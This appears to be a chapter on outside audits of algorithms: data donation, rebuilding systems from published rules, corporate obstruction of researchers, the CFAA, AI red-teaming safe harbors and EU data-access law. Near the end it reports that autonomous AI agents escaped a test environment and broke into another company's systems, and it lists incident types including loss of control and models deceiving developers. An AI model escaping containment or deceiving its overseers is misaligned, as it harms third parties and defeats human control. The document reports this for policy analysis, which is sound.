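For *Dollars to Megabits* (2022), the newsroom The Markup collected more than 800,000 internet offers from four American providers in 38 cities. Its program entered home addresses into the providers' lookup pages and recorded the speeds and prices offered. The reporters then used census data to compare neighbourhoods. The providers often charged some homes the same price as others for a much slower connection, and lower-income areas got the worst deals in nine out of ten cities.

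The reporters could not tell a resident's race or income from an address, so they had to use neighbourhood averages. This can hide much of a gap between individuals. Suppose a company makes bad offers to 40% of Black households and 20% of white ones, wherever they live. Then 34% of households get a bad offer in an area that is 70% Black and 30% white, compared with 26% in an area with the reverse mix. An auditor comparing the two areas would find a gap of eight percentage points, although the gap between Black and white households is 20.

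The Markup's comparison is less affected by this, because providers build networks by area and the reporters were partly studying neighbourhoods. The reporters still could not establish why the offers differed. Providers denied discriminating and pointed to the cost of maintaining older equipment, but the reporters could not confirm or refute this from a list of offers.

### Donated data: FairFare

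Some results are visible only to the person who receives them. In data donation, auditors ask many of these people for their records, check that the records are accurate, and pool them. Donors need a reason to trust the project, so auditors often work through a union or a community group.

For *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) worked with a Colorado union of rideshare drivers that wanted to know the platform's "take rate", the share of a passenger's fare that the company keeps. The researchers first proposed that drivers display a code that passengers could scan to report what they had paid. Drivers objected that a passenger might complain and the platform might then close the driver's account.

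The team switched to Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves a driver's pay records with the driver's permission. To check the records, one researcher took rides with another who drove for Uber, and they compared the amounts. The team left out Lyft because its records did not include the passenger's price. A driver using FairFare consents, links an Uber account, answers a short survey and then sees their own take rate. The union receives only pooled results.

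Forty-five drivers contributed data on 76,625 Uber rides from January 2017 to November 2024. The average fare was $24.71 and Uber's average fee was $7.44. The researchers put Uber's average take rate, its share of the fare, at 30%. Drivers had guessed 55% and considered 21% fair.

The 30% figure depends on several choices. The researchers removed rides on which Uber lost money, for example because it had given the passenger a discount, which raises the average. They also left out bonuses paid to drivers. Their formula excludes tips from the fare, and applying it to the average amounts gives 34%. Both figures can be correct, because the average of thousands of separate rates need not equal the rate calculated from average amounts, but anyone quoting a figure should specify how it was calculated.

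The comparison between airport rides and other rides is also less clear than it looks. Calacci and colleagues report that Uber takes a larger cut of airport rides, based on the most common rate, which was 28.5% for airport rides and 27.2% for other rides. But the average rate was slightly lower for airport rides (29%) than for all rides (30%).

The number of rides makes the sample look bigger than it is, because each driver supplied about 1,700 on average and a driver's rides tend to resemble one another. Volunteers may also differ from other drivers. Suppose Uber keeps 25% from half of all drivers and 35% from the rest, for a true average of 30%. If the second group is three times as likely to sign up, the sample will show 32.5%, and recruiting more drivers in the same way will not correct the error. By late 2024, more than 500 drivers across the country had donated over 800,000 rides, which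 reduces chance variation but not necessarily this bias.

Uber also changed how it set pay during those eight years. The researchers believe it moved many American markets from fixed rates per mile and minute to algorithmic pricing in early 2022, but Uber does not publish the dates. The take rate peaked at about 44% around 2021–2022 and fell to about 24% in 2024. An average over the whole period therefore combines different pricing systems, and the data cannot show how much of the change in the take rate the new algorithm caused.

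In 2024 Colorado passed a law that requires rideshare companies to show drivers what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Two union organisers said FairFare had helped them prepare for the negotiations, though the researchers could not trace any of the law's wording to their data. The organisers had little reason to be critical, because they had a continuing relationship with the researchers, one of whom worked part-time for the union. They found rides where the company kept 80% or more of the fare especially useful, while the average share was lower than many drivers had expected.

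### Rebuilding a system from its published rules

When an owner publishes its system's rules, an auditor can turn them into a program and run it on data about real or invented people. Missouri published its rules in 2018, when it proposed a new algorithm for deciding who could get publicly funded help at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and taking medicine.

The rules in Missouri's eligibility algorithm are simple but numerous. *A Toolkit for Providers and Participants to Understand Missouri's New Eligibility Process* (2024), by Legal Services of Eastern Missouri and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, explains that the final version uses 39 of the more than 250 questions in a standard assessment, sorts them into 12 categories and awards points through if/then statements. An earlier version, the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Draft LOC Algorithm 2.2* (2020), presumes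 that anyone in a coma qualifies and gives other people points for particular combinations of answers.

Even published rules can be ambiguous. One rule in that draft joins several conditions with "and" and "or", and only the indentation shows which conditions belong together. A program that ignored the indentation could award nine points to someone who met just one condition. An auditor should therefore test the rebuilt version against cases that the state has already scored.

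The number of people who would lose care depended on how real applicants answered, so outsiders could not predict it from the rules alone. The state could have obtained such answers easily, but outsiders had to collect them. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes how legal aid organisations and outside researchers got home-care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients. The coalition could then estimate how the proposed algorithm would affect those patients before it came into use.

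Osman and colleagues, who appear to describe the same audit, report that the first version would have disqualified as many as 66% of the people then eligible. If the sample included all 1,200 patients, the sampling error would be only about three percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether the nurses' patients resembled everyone else in the programme. The result surprised the state, which had not intended to remove so many people. It revised the rules and hired the consultancy Mercer to audit version 2.2, which would have cut off 19%. The state estimated that the next version, 2.3, would cut off 8% to 9%, but did not audit it.

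This method shows causes better than the others do, at least for the scoring, because the auditor can trace every point. For example, Missouri's regulations award points for therapy that a person is supposed to receive each week, but the algorithm counts the sessions received in the previous seven days. Someone who missed that week's sessions could score zero where the state's assessment for nursing homes would give three points.

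Advocates have also used the published rules in individual cases. *HCBS PreScreen Instructions* (2022) comes with a spreadsheet that scores a person under Missouri's algorithm, so that a care provider can challenge the state's assessment if the results differ. But the spreadsheet does not check the answers entered into it, so if a state assessor wrongly records that someone can bathe alone, entering that answer will reproduce the mistake.

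### Whether owners then drop the system

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, using news reports, court documents and other public material. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems by the time of the study. The researchers concluded that large, targeted external audits were "highly effective" in getting owners to abandon systems. Their main example is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit that found commercial facial-analysis systems were less accurate for women and people with darker skin. Many organisations cited it when they later suspended the sale or use of facial recognition.

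The study supports the claim that audits can lead owners to drop a system, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do. The researchers chose well-documented cases from a range of fields, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. They do not count how many of the 24 followed an audit, and few owners explained their decisions. Audits also tended to come with press coverage, protests or lawsuits. Oregon halted a tool for screening child-welfare calls two weeks after an Associated Press story, but a US senator had contacted the agency during those two weeks.

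Other owners kept using their systems despite criticism. Jordan was still using an algorithm to allocate cash assistance after Human Rights Watch published a critical investigation in 2023. Chile's government rejected an external audit which found that a child-protection score conflated poverty with danger. COMPAS, which is not among the 40 cases, also remained in use after ProPublica's investigation. Owners abandoned consumer products faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them, and they rarely revisited an abandoned system's past decisions.

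Missouri's algorithm shows how hard it can be to classify an outcome. The study presents it as a system whose owner published its plans and dropped them before they could do harm. The state did drop the first version, but from late 2021 it used a revised one alongside the old rules, and anyone who qualified under either could get care. The revised algorithm fully replaced the old rules on 1 October 2024, four months after the study appeared. According to KBIA's *Missourians with disabilities and seniors could lose at-home care* (2024), the state said that 7,818 of the roughly 68,000 people in the programme were at risk of losing their care. It also said that 7,708 people had qualified since 2021 who would not have under the old rules.

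## Why companies refuse access and how they block outsiders

When companies refuse access, it is usually to protect trade secrets, security or users' privacy, though some also fear legal liability. A company can often protect the first three by limiting how an audit works, because the risk lies in what an auditor might take or expose. Liability is harder to deal with because the company fears what the audit will find.

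### Trade secrets and security

An auditor can work out a simple model's formula without seeing it. Suppose a bank's model multiplies each of 20 facts about an applicant by a weight, adds a constant, and uses the standard logistic function to convert the total into a score s between 0 and 1. The auditor can recover the total by calculating ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). For an application with every input set to zero, the total is the constant. The auditor then submits 20 more applications, each with a different input set to 1 and the rest at zero, and subtracts the constant from each total to get that input's weight. An auditor can therefore copy the whole model with 21 queries, but needs about 3,120 to detect a five-point gap between two groups.

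Hiding the scores gives only limited protection against copying. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and recording 20 numbers to about three decimal places takes 200 bits. Copying the model this way therefore needs at least 200 answers, which is still far fewer than the audit uses.

The risk that someone could copy a model through queries is real for small scoring systems. It is much lower for a large language model, which has billions of weights, although a rival could train its own model on a large number of the answers. Paying customers can send the same queries as an auditor, so limiting everyone's queries protects the model better than banning tests.

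Queries can also extract training data. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies of language models leaking private information. A tester who looks for such leaks may end up holding a stranger's personal details. But a criminal could find the same leak, and the stranger is better off if the tester finds it first and reports it. I think the privacy risk justifies rules on how testers store what they find, but not a ban on looking for leaks.

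### Legal liability

Several people interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the 2022 field scan, said companies avoid audits because of what they might learn. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing company Parity, said many legal teams believe they have some protection if they don't know how much their models discriminate. An internal audit lead at a social media company said colleagues did not want to investigate their data, because they would find a problem and then have to fix it. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now research institute said lawyers would not allow internal audits because they wanted to keep "plausible deniability around harm".

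Refusing an audit of its hiring system can make sense for a company, especially if it expects the audit to be accurate. An applicant's lawyers can demand the audit report in court, and a company that reads it and changes nothing will struggle to deny intent. Refusing doesn't remove the legal risk, because under American employment law an employer can be liable for a selection method with a discriminatory effect even if nobody intended it.

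The interviewees were auditors and a critic of the industry, not company lawyers, and they mainly described audits that a company runs or commissions itself. The motive probably applies at least as strongly to audits by outsiders, whose findings the company cannot keep private. But a company is unlikely to give this reason in public. When Facebook blocked two groups of researchers in 2021, it cited its terms of service and people's privacy.

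### Facebook against NYU and AlgorithmWatch

Facebook publishes an archive of political ads, but Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, then both at New York University, found that it left out how advertisers had targeted the ads. WHYY's *How external researchers struggle to understand the 'black box' of Facebook* explains that they got around this with Ad Observer, a browser tool that volunteers installed. The tool sent the researchers each ad that Facebook showed a volunteer and the targeting information that came with it.

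Two weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter. It also told them to take down their earlier results, according to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that represented them. Facebook closed their accounts on 3 August 2021, hours after Edelson told the company that they were studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol.

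*Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* (Carroll, 2021) quotes a statement in which Facebook said it had tried for months to give the researchers the access they wanted in a way that protected privacy. The company also suggested that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission had required the ban. Samuel Levine, then acting head of the commission's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that this was inaccurate, as Facebook had by then acknowledged. The settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

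The ban also did little for privacy. The journalist Julia Angwin pointed out that Facebook took no action against the browser tool that collected the disputed data. Closing the researchers' accounts cut them off from the ad archive and from CrowdTangle, Facebook's own tool for tracking posts. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got data through the project also lost access. The letter of October 2020 shows that Facebook had objected to the tool long before the researchers turned to the Capitol attack, although the timing of the ban looks like retaliation for that work.

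Both researchers were still banned when WHYY spoke to them, and relied on a research partner for data. Their group, Cybersecurity for Democracy, still offers Ad Observer and a public site for searching political ads.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, did not continue its study of Instagram. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed its browser add-on, which recorded what Instagram showed in their feeds. The results suggested that Instagram encouraged people to post pictures presenting their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians reached more people with pictures that contained no text. Facebook, which owned Instagram, denied both findings.

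In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that its add-on broke Facebook's ban on automated data collection, and that the company would move to "more formal engagement" unless the group resolved the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the company had made no such threat.

Facebook had a better privacy argument against AlgorithmWatch than it had in New York. A volunteer can agree to share their own feed, but the feed contains photographs of people who never agreed. AlgorithmWatch replied that it deleted those people's data as soon as it reached the server. European privacy law treats even brief collection as processing but makes some allowance for research, so the deletion does not settle whether the project was lawful. No court considered the question. AlgorithmWatch ended the project on 13 July 2021 and deleted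 its data because it could not risk going to court against a company worth a trillion dollars. Its media partners kept anonymised copies.

A small group may abandon an audit even if it expects to win any lawsuit that follows. Suppose the audit costs $50,000, the chance of a lawsuit is 5%, and a successful defence costs $1 million. The expected legal bill is $50,000, which doubles the expected cost of the audit. A large newspaper can spread that risk over many investigations, but a $1 million bill could close a small non-profit.

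Companies can also cut off data they supply themselves, usually without having to make a legal argument. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle* criticised Facebook for cutting back the tool, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed it in 2024. X, formerly Twitter, replaced free access to its data feed with paid access in 2023.

### Clearview's subpoenas and X's lawsuit

Clearview AI sells facial recognition to police forces, using billions of photographs it scraped from websites. In August 2021 it subpoenaed some of the groups that had first exposed its work, as Politico reported in *'Chilling': Facial recognition firm Clearview AI hits watchdog groups with subpoenas* (2021). The subpoenas went to Open the Government, its analyst Freddy Martinez, and Lucy Parsons Labs, a police-accountability group Martinez had founded. Clearview demanded their correspondence with journalists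 about the company and what they had learned about it from public records.

Clearview's lawyer said the company needed the material to defend itself in other lawsuits, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI subpoenas advocacy groups*. Techdirt's *Clearview Suffers Brief Bout Of Better Judgment, Drops Subpoena* objected that Open the Government was not a party to the litigation, and that anyone could already download its records requests from a website. The demand for correspondence was more serious, since people may stop talking to an auditor if their emails could end up with the company. In American civil cases, a lawyer can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, so it is up to the recipient to contest it.

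Clearview withdrew the subpoenas within days of Politico's report. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, cited their scope and his "strong view of freedom of the press", according to FedScoop's *Facial recognition contractor Clearview AI withdraws subpoenas served on nonprofit*. The withdrawal ended the dispute before any court decided whether Clearview was entitled to the documents.

In 2023 X went further and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that later tested ChatGPT with accounts for 13-year-olds. The group had scraped posts from X for reports on hate speech there. In its California lawsuit, X accused the group of breach of contract, because X's terms prohibit scraping, and of breaking a federal computer-crime law. X said the reports had cost it millions of dollars in advertising.

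The main question is whether X can treat lost advertising as damage caused by scraping. Copying the posts probably cost X very little, and the large losses came from how advertisers reacted to the reports. X did not sue for defamation, which is how a company would normally seek compensation for criticism and would have required X to show that the criticism was false. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. Knight Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* reports his reasoning that X was using a contract term to avoid the high standard for defamation and that its real aim was to punish the group for its speech. MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers* reports that he told X at an earlier hearing that it could recover lost advertising only if the loss was foreseeable when the group agreed to the terms.

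On appeal, X argues that it sued over the scraping, not the reports. It also says the group is an activist organisation and was not gathering news, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. X is right that a good cause does not normally excuse breaking a contract. But if it could recover lost advertising revenue this way, auditors who scraped a website would owe more in damages if their findings were more persuasive, even if every finding was true.

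The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026 and has yet to rule, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. Law360 reported in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* that the judges sounded sceptical of X. One questioned the claim for damages, and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. Even a clear American ruling may not protect critics from lawsuits abroad. X is suing another watchdog, Media Matters, in Ireland, and in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had blocked that case.

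### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which X invoked, also worries auditors who have never received a letter citing it. The Act makes it a federal crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. If a website's terms of service determine who has authorisation, anyone who breaks those terms by scraping the site or opening a fake account could be committing a crime. The journalist interviewed for the 2022 field scan said the law "constantly hangs as a specter over the work we do".

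Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who later audited pymetrics, challenged the law in 2016 with two other academics and a media organisation. They wanted to create fictitious job seekers and vacancies on hiring websites, including LinkedIn, Monster and Glassdoor, to test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. They planned to state in each profile that it was not real and to pay any fees, but they acknowledged that this would still break the sites' terms.

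In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not alone a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The court held that people access a computer without authorisation only if they bypass a barrier such as a password check. The researchers who brought the case would not bypass one, because they would log in with credentials the sites had issued to them, though under false names. The judge added that terms of service are too long and change too often to give people fair notice of what is criminal, and that making violations a crime would let each website's owner write its own criminal law.

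The judge did not decide whether the constitutional right to free speech protects this kind of research. The ruling also did not forbid the government to prosecute, so the researchers appealed, as ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr* explains. They dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, which held that the Act does not cover people who have authorised access to information but use it for an improper purpose. But in a footnote the Supreme Court left open whether a contract or policy can determine who has access.

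Website owners can still bring civil claims. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), listed breach of contract and trespass among them. He also warned that a cease-and-desist letter might end the researchers' authorisation to use a public website, and wrote that he would not volunteer for the project without the websites' cooperation. Foley & Lardner's *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace* advised businesses to send such a letter, because it may be enough to prove that later access was unauthorised.

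In May 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. It also said it would not prosecute most cases in which someone only exceeded the access a contract allows, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022). Researchers cannot use the policy as a defence in court, and companies can still sue them.

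The policy defines security research as looking for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include bias. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws to companies, therefore asked the department to extend the policy to good-faith tests for discrimination and other harms (*Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA*, 2024). The gap matters less for auditors who only break terms of service, because prosecutors should leave most of those cases alone anyway. But an auditor who gets around a technical barrier to test for bias may not have the protection that the policy gives a good-faith security researcher.

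### Safe harbors for testing AI

AI companies can usually stop a test of their chatbots without going to court. Longpre and colleagues point out that auditors need an account to use the leading models, and that the answers are not public, so a company can end an audit by closing the account. The companies' terms prohibit testing for most of the sensitive flaws. Some researchers have lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Others choose milder tests to avoid trouble, or share their findings only with close colleagues. The evidence for this caution comes from informal discussions among Longpre's team and their colleagues, so it illustrates the problem but does not establish how common it is.

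"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow company rules for reporting flaws (a legal safe harbor), and not to suspend those researchers' accounts (a technical safe harbor). To stop criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or non-profits decide whose accounts to protect, or it could suspend accounts as usual and offer a transparent appeal.

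If universities choose who is approved, reporters and small community groups may find it harder to get in. Appeals are open to everyone, but an auditor can lose weeks of work while waiting, and the model may change in that time. A safe harbor gives no access to a model's internals, and it does not help anyone audit software that the public cannot use, such as a bank's lending model. The company may also still decide who counts as acting in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over this in 2024, according to the Knight Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

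OpenAI went furthest in response to the proposal. After seeing a draft, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", according to the summary *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*. Google and Meta had legal protections for security research. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy covers people who test "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and restricts what they may disclose. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

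None of these policies, as described, clearly protects someone who tests whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice. An academic could argue that the term "model safety" in OpenAI's policy covers bias, but a reporter would also have to argue that journalism counts as academic research.

In January 2026 HackerOne launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that any organisation can adopt (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It sensibly addresses some of the companies' fears by treating copying a system to build a competing product, taking sensitive data, or withholding findings until someone pays as possible signs of bad faith. It is less clear on research into bias. Researchers must use what they learn mainly to promote the security or safety of the system "or those who use such AI system". The user of a hiring tool is the employer, so a strict reading could exclude rejected applicants.

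The promise also binds only the organisation that makes it. If an employer adopts the text for a hiring tool built on another company's language model, the auditor has the employer's permission but not the model developer's.

### Reporting flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, so that a company can reproduce a problem quickly. It also calls on companies to accept reports about more than security and to give legal protection to the people who send them. A shared system would pass each report to everyone affected, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's.

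Delaying publication of audit findings is a practice borrowed from software security, where a researcher often tells the company about a flaw first and waits for a repair before publishing. The delay makes sense if publication would teach criminals how to exploit the flaw. It makes less sense for a discriminatory hiring tool, because rejected applicants need to know about the bias while they can still complain, and repairing the tool does not undo past rejections. A reporting system that covers both security flaws and bias needs different deadlines for each, or companies could use the security rules to keep findings of bias quiet.

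### Checking a model without seeing it

Some technical methods let an auditor test a system while its owner keeps the model and data private. In one, the auditor writes the test, the company runs it in a sealed computing environment, and the auditor receives only the totals. Totals can still reveal information about individuals. For example, if 212 of 500 applicants were accepted, and the count falls to 211 when the auditor leaves out one person, that person was accepted. The company can prevent this with differential privacy or by limiting how many questions the auditor may ask.

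Another method guards against cheating by the company. Before the audit, the company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a kind of fingerprint that it cannot later match to a different model. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each answer, which shows, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced the answer from the auditor's input. A company that answered with the model's response to a different input, as in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, could not produce a valid proof.

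Producing such proofs takes far more computing than producing the answers, which makes them hard to use with the largest models. They also cannot show that customers get the same model as the auditor, unless customers' answers come with proofs too. In sealed testing, an auditor who must submit every test in advance cannot easily follow up on an odd result. Both methods also need the company's cooperation. They can protect its secrets and its users' data, but a company that fears what an audit will find has as much reason to refuse a sealed test as an open one.

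## Legal rights to data for outside auditors

A company that fears what an audit will find may cooperate only if the law requires it to. Public-records laws apply to public agencies, so they rarely help with a private company's system. The strongest right against private companies comes from Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to share data with researchers.

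The Act's strictest rules cover services that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. The European Commission decides which services qualify. Its list includes Google, TikTok, X and LinkedIn, and the Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). The Act has no category for AI chatbots, so the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company, so researchers should be able to request ChatGPT's data from about December 2026. The Act does not cover a bank's lending model or a hiring tool that a small company sells to employers.

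### Applying for private data

Article 40 contains two rights. One covers data that a platform does not make public. Under the EU's detailed rules on this right, a "delegated act" in force since 29 October 2025, researchers can request data such as records of what individual users saw and clicked on, the data behind recommendations, results from tests of new features, and records of content moderation.

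Only a "vetted researcher" can get this data. Each EU country has a regulator for the Act, called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the platform has its European base decides who qualifies. That is usually Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services on the list when it published *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

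A researcher can apply to the Irish regulator directly or through the regulator in their own country, which gives a preliminary opinion and passes the application on. If the Irish regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that handing it over would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must propose another way to meet the request, such as different data or a more secure form of access.

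These grounds match the better reasons that companies give for refusing audits. Fear of legal liability is not one of the grounds, and a platform cannot refuse just by citing trade secrets. But it can still delay access. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide for clients, lists mediation as a further step. According to the guide, a platform that thinks the researcher is entitled to no data may need to appeal under Irish law. The regulator can also withdraw access later if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

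Researchers also have to request data they have never seen. The rules require platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold. But Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial in a September 2026 talk, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026). A researcher who wants to compare several platforms must apply separately for each.

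### The first applications

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don't succeed* how the Irish regulator refused one of the first applications. Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts with particular hashtags, content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and received the refusal on 19 February 2026.

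The table sets the reasons for the refusal against the seven conditions that Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists.

| Condition for a vetted researcher | Result for the TikTok application |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a research organisation | Not proved |
| Is independent of commercial interests | Not explained fully enough |
| Has disclosed who funds the research | Not a reason for refusal |
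| Can keep the data secure and confidential | Not proved |
| Needs all the data and dates requested | Not justified fully enough |
| Studies systemic risks in the EU, or measures against them | Not a reason for refusal |
| Will publish the results free of charge | Unclear what the team could publish without exposing personal data |

The team's topic fell within "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. The team failed the first condition, although all its members worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and now think an application needs a university's lawyers, data-protection officer and security staff from the start. But the regulator published its guidance only in the month it refused the team, and two of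 the three members had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 would work, so a less experienced team would probably have done no better.

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Weller said on 16 September that they had approved none. The rules allow 80 working days for a decision, which for applications filed by 19 May ended around 10 September. So regulators had either refused all 49, missed the deadline for some, or treated some as incomplete. The last seems likely for many of them, because Weller also said that regulators go through several rounds of questions before they consider approval. These figures are not enough to calculate a success rate, but almost eleven months after the rules took effect, no researcher had yet obtained private data under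 them.

### Public data and the case against X

The second right covers data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and the number of people who liked them. Researchers apply directly to the platform and do not need a university post or a regulator's approval. They must still meet similar conditions on funding, independence and security, and must study systemic risks in the EU. The right can save an auditor from scraping the site or paying commercial prices for the data.

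Each platform runs its own application process, so results differ widely. X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. The applications may differ in quality, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. The decision covered X's paid verification marks, its archive of advertisements and its treatment of researchers. The Commission found that X's procedures put obstacles in researchers' way, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X's terms of service also contributed to the breach by banning researchers from collecting public data independently, as Pingen (2025) notes in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.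 X had relied on a ban of this kind when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in California.

In its plan to comply with the Digital Services Act, X promised to screen applications faster, supply the data for free and stop using its terms to prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of how X proposed to have the changes audited. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan in July 2026. X must submit an external audit of the changes, presumably from a firm it hires, which would make it a second-party audit.

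X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes, more than three years after the Commission opened its investigation in December 2023. Peers points out that the courts have not settled whether individuals can sue under the Act, so a researcher whom a platform turns away can do little in the meantime except complain. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Scott (2026) reports in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that its fines under the Act so far total €870 million, 86% of it from the Chinese shopping sites AliExpress and Temu. On 4 December 2026 the Commission began a six-week consultation on how the Act has worked, including what role outside groups should have in enforcing it.

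### Journalists and small civil-society groups

Under the Act's preamble, a "research organisation" may include a civil-society group that does scientific research mainly to support its public-interest mission. Weller told her audience that only academics can become vetted researchers, which is slightly too narrow. AlgorithmWatch could probably argue that it qualifies. ProPublica would find it harder because its main purpose is reporting, and a commercial newspaper would also have to show that its research was independent of commercial interests.

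A small group that fits the definition still has to satisfy the regulator on data security and privacy law, and a team from two universities failed to do so. The right to public data suits such groups better. It explicitly includes researchers at non-profit organisations, although the platform initially decides whether an investigation counts as research.

Reporters could instead work with a university, but they might not be allowed to see the raw data. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to prevent researchers from sharing it with anyone outside the team. Outsiders would then also find it harder to catch mistakes than they did with the COMPAS data that ProPublica published, where they found one.

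### The gap in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many of the systems that auditors most want to examine. Most AI systems that rank job applicants, score borrowers or help decide who gets welfare count as high-risk under the Act, and their providers must document how they work. Critics object that the Act gives outside researchers and civil-society groups no right to see that documentation, the data or the systems themselves. A public database will list high-risk systems, but the companies write most of the entries, and entries for policing and migration systems will not be public.

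Defenders of the Act reply that regulators hold these powers, and on paper they can see more than any vetted researcher. They can demand a provider's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks are not enough. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documentation and ask for a test of the system. Anyone can complain to a regulator, and people affected by some high-risk decisions can demand an explanation. Another argument for leaving outsiders out is practical, since the Digital Services Act's strictest rules bind a few dozen huge services at most, whereas the AI Act covers many providers, some too small to handle a stream of requests from researchers.

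That is a good reason to limit who can request data and how often, but a weak one for denying outsiders all access. A regulator with a small staff will mostly follow up problems that someone has already noticed, and outsiders need evidence to notice them. The public-records law that gave Lighthouse Reports access to Rotterdam's welfare model would not have worked against a private lender. Regulators and outsiders can also both have access, since Article 40 gives regulators their own right to a platform's data.

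Still, judging by the first applications, copying Article 40 into the AI Act would not have achieved much yet. Regulators' powers over high-risk systems may also take time to have an effect. The main duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

### California's SB 53 and proposals in Congress

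No US federal law gives outside auditors rights like those in Article 40. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, instead requires developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose information. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, including how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

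In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* notes that OpenAI had no duty to report this under SB 53, because the law defines a critical safety incident so narrowly. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury;
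- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

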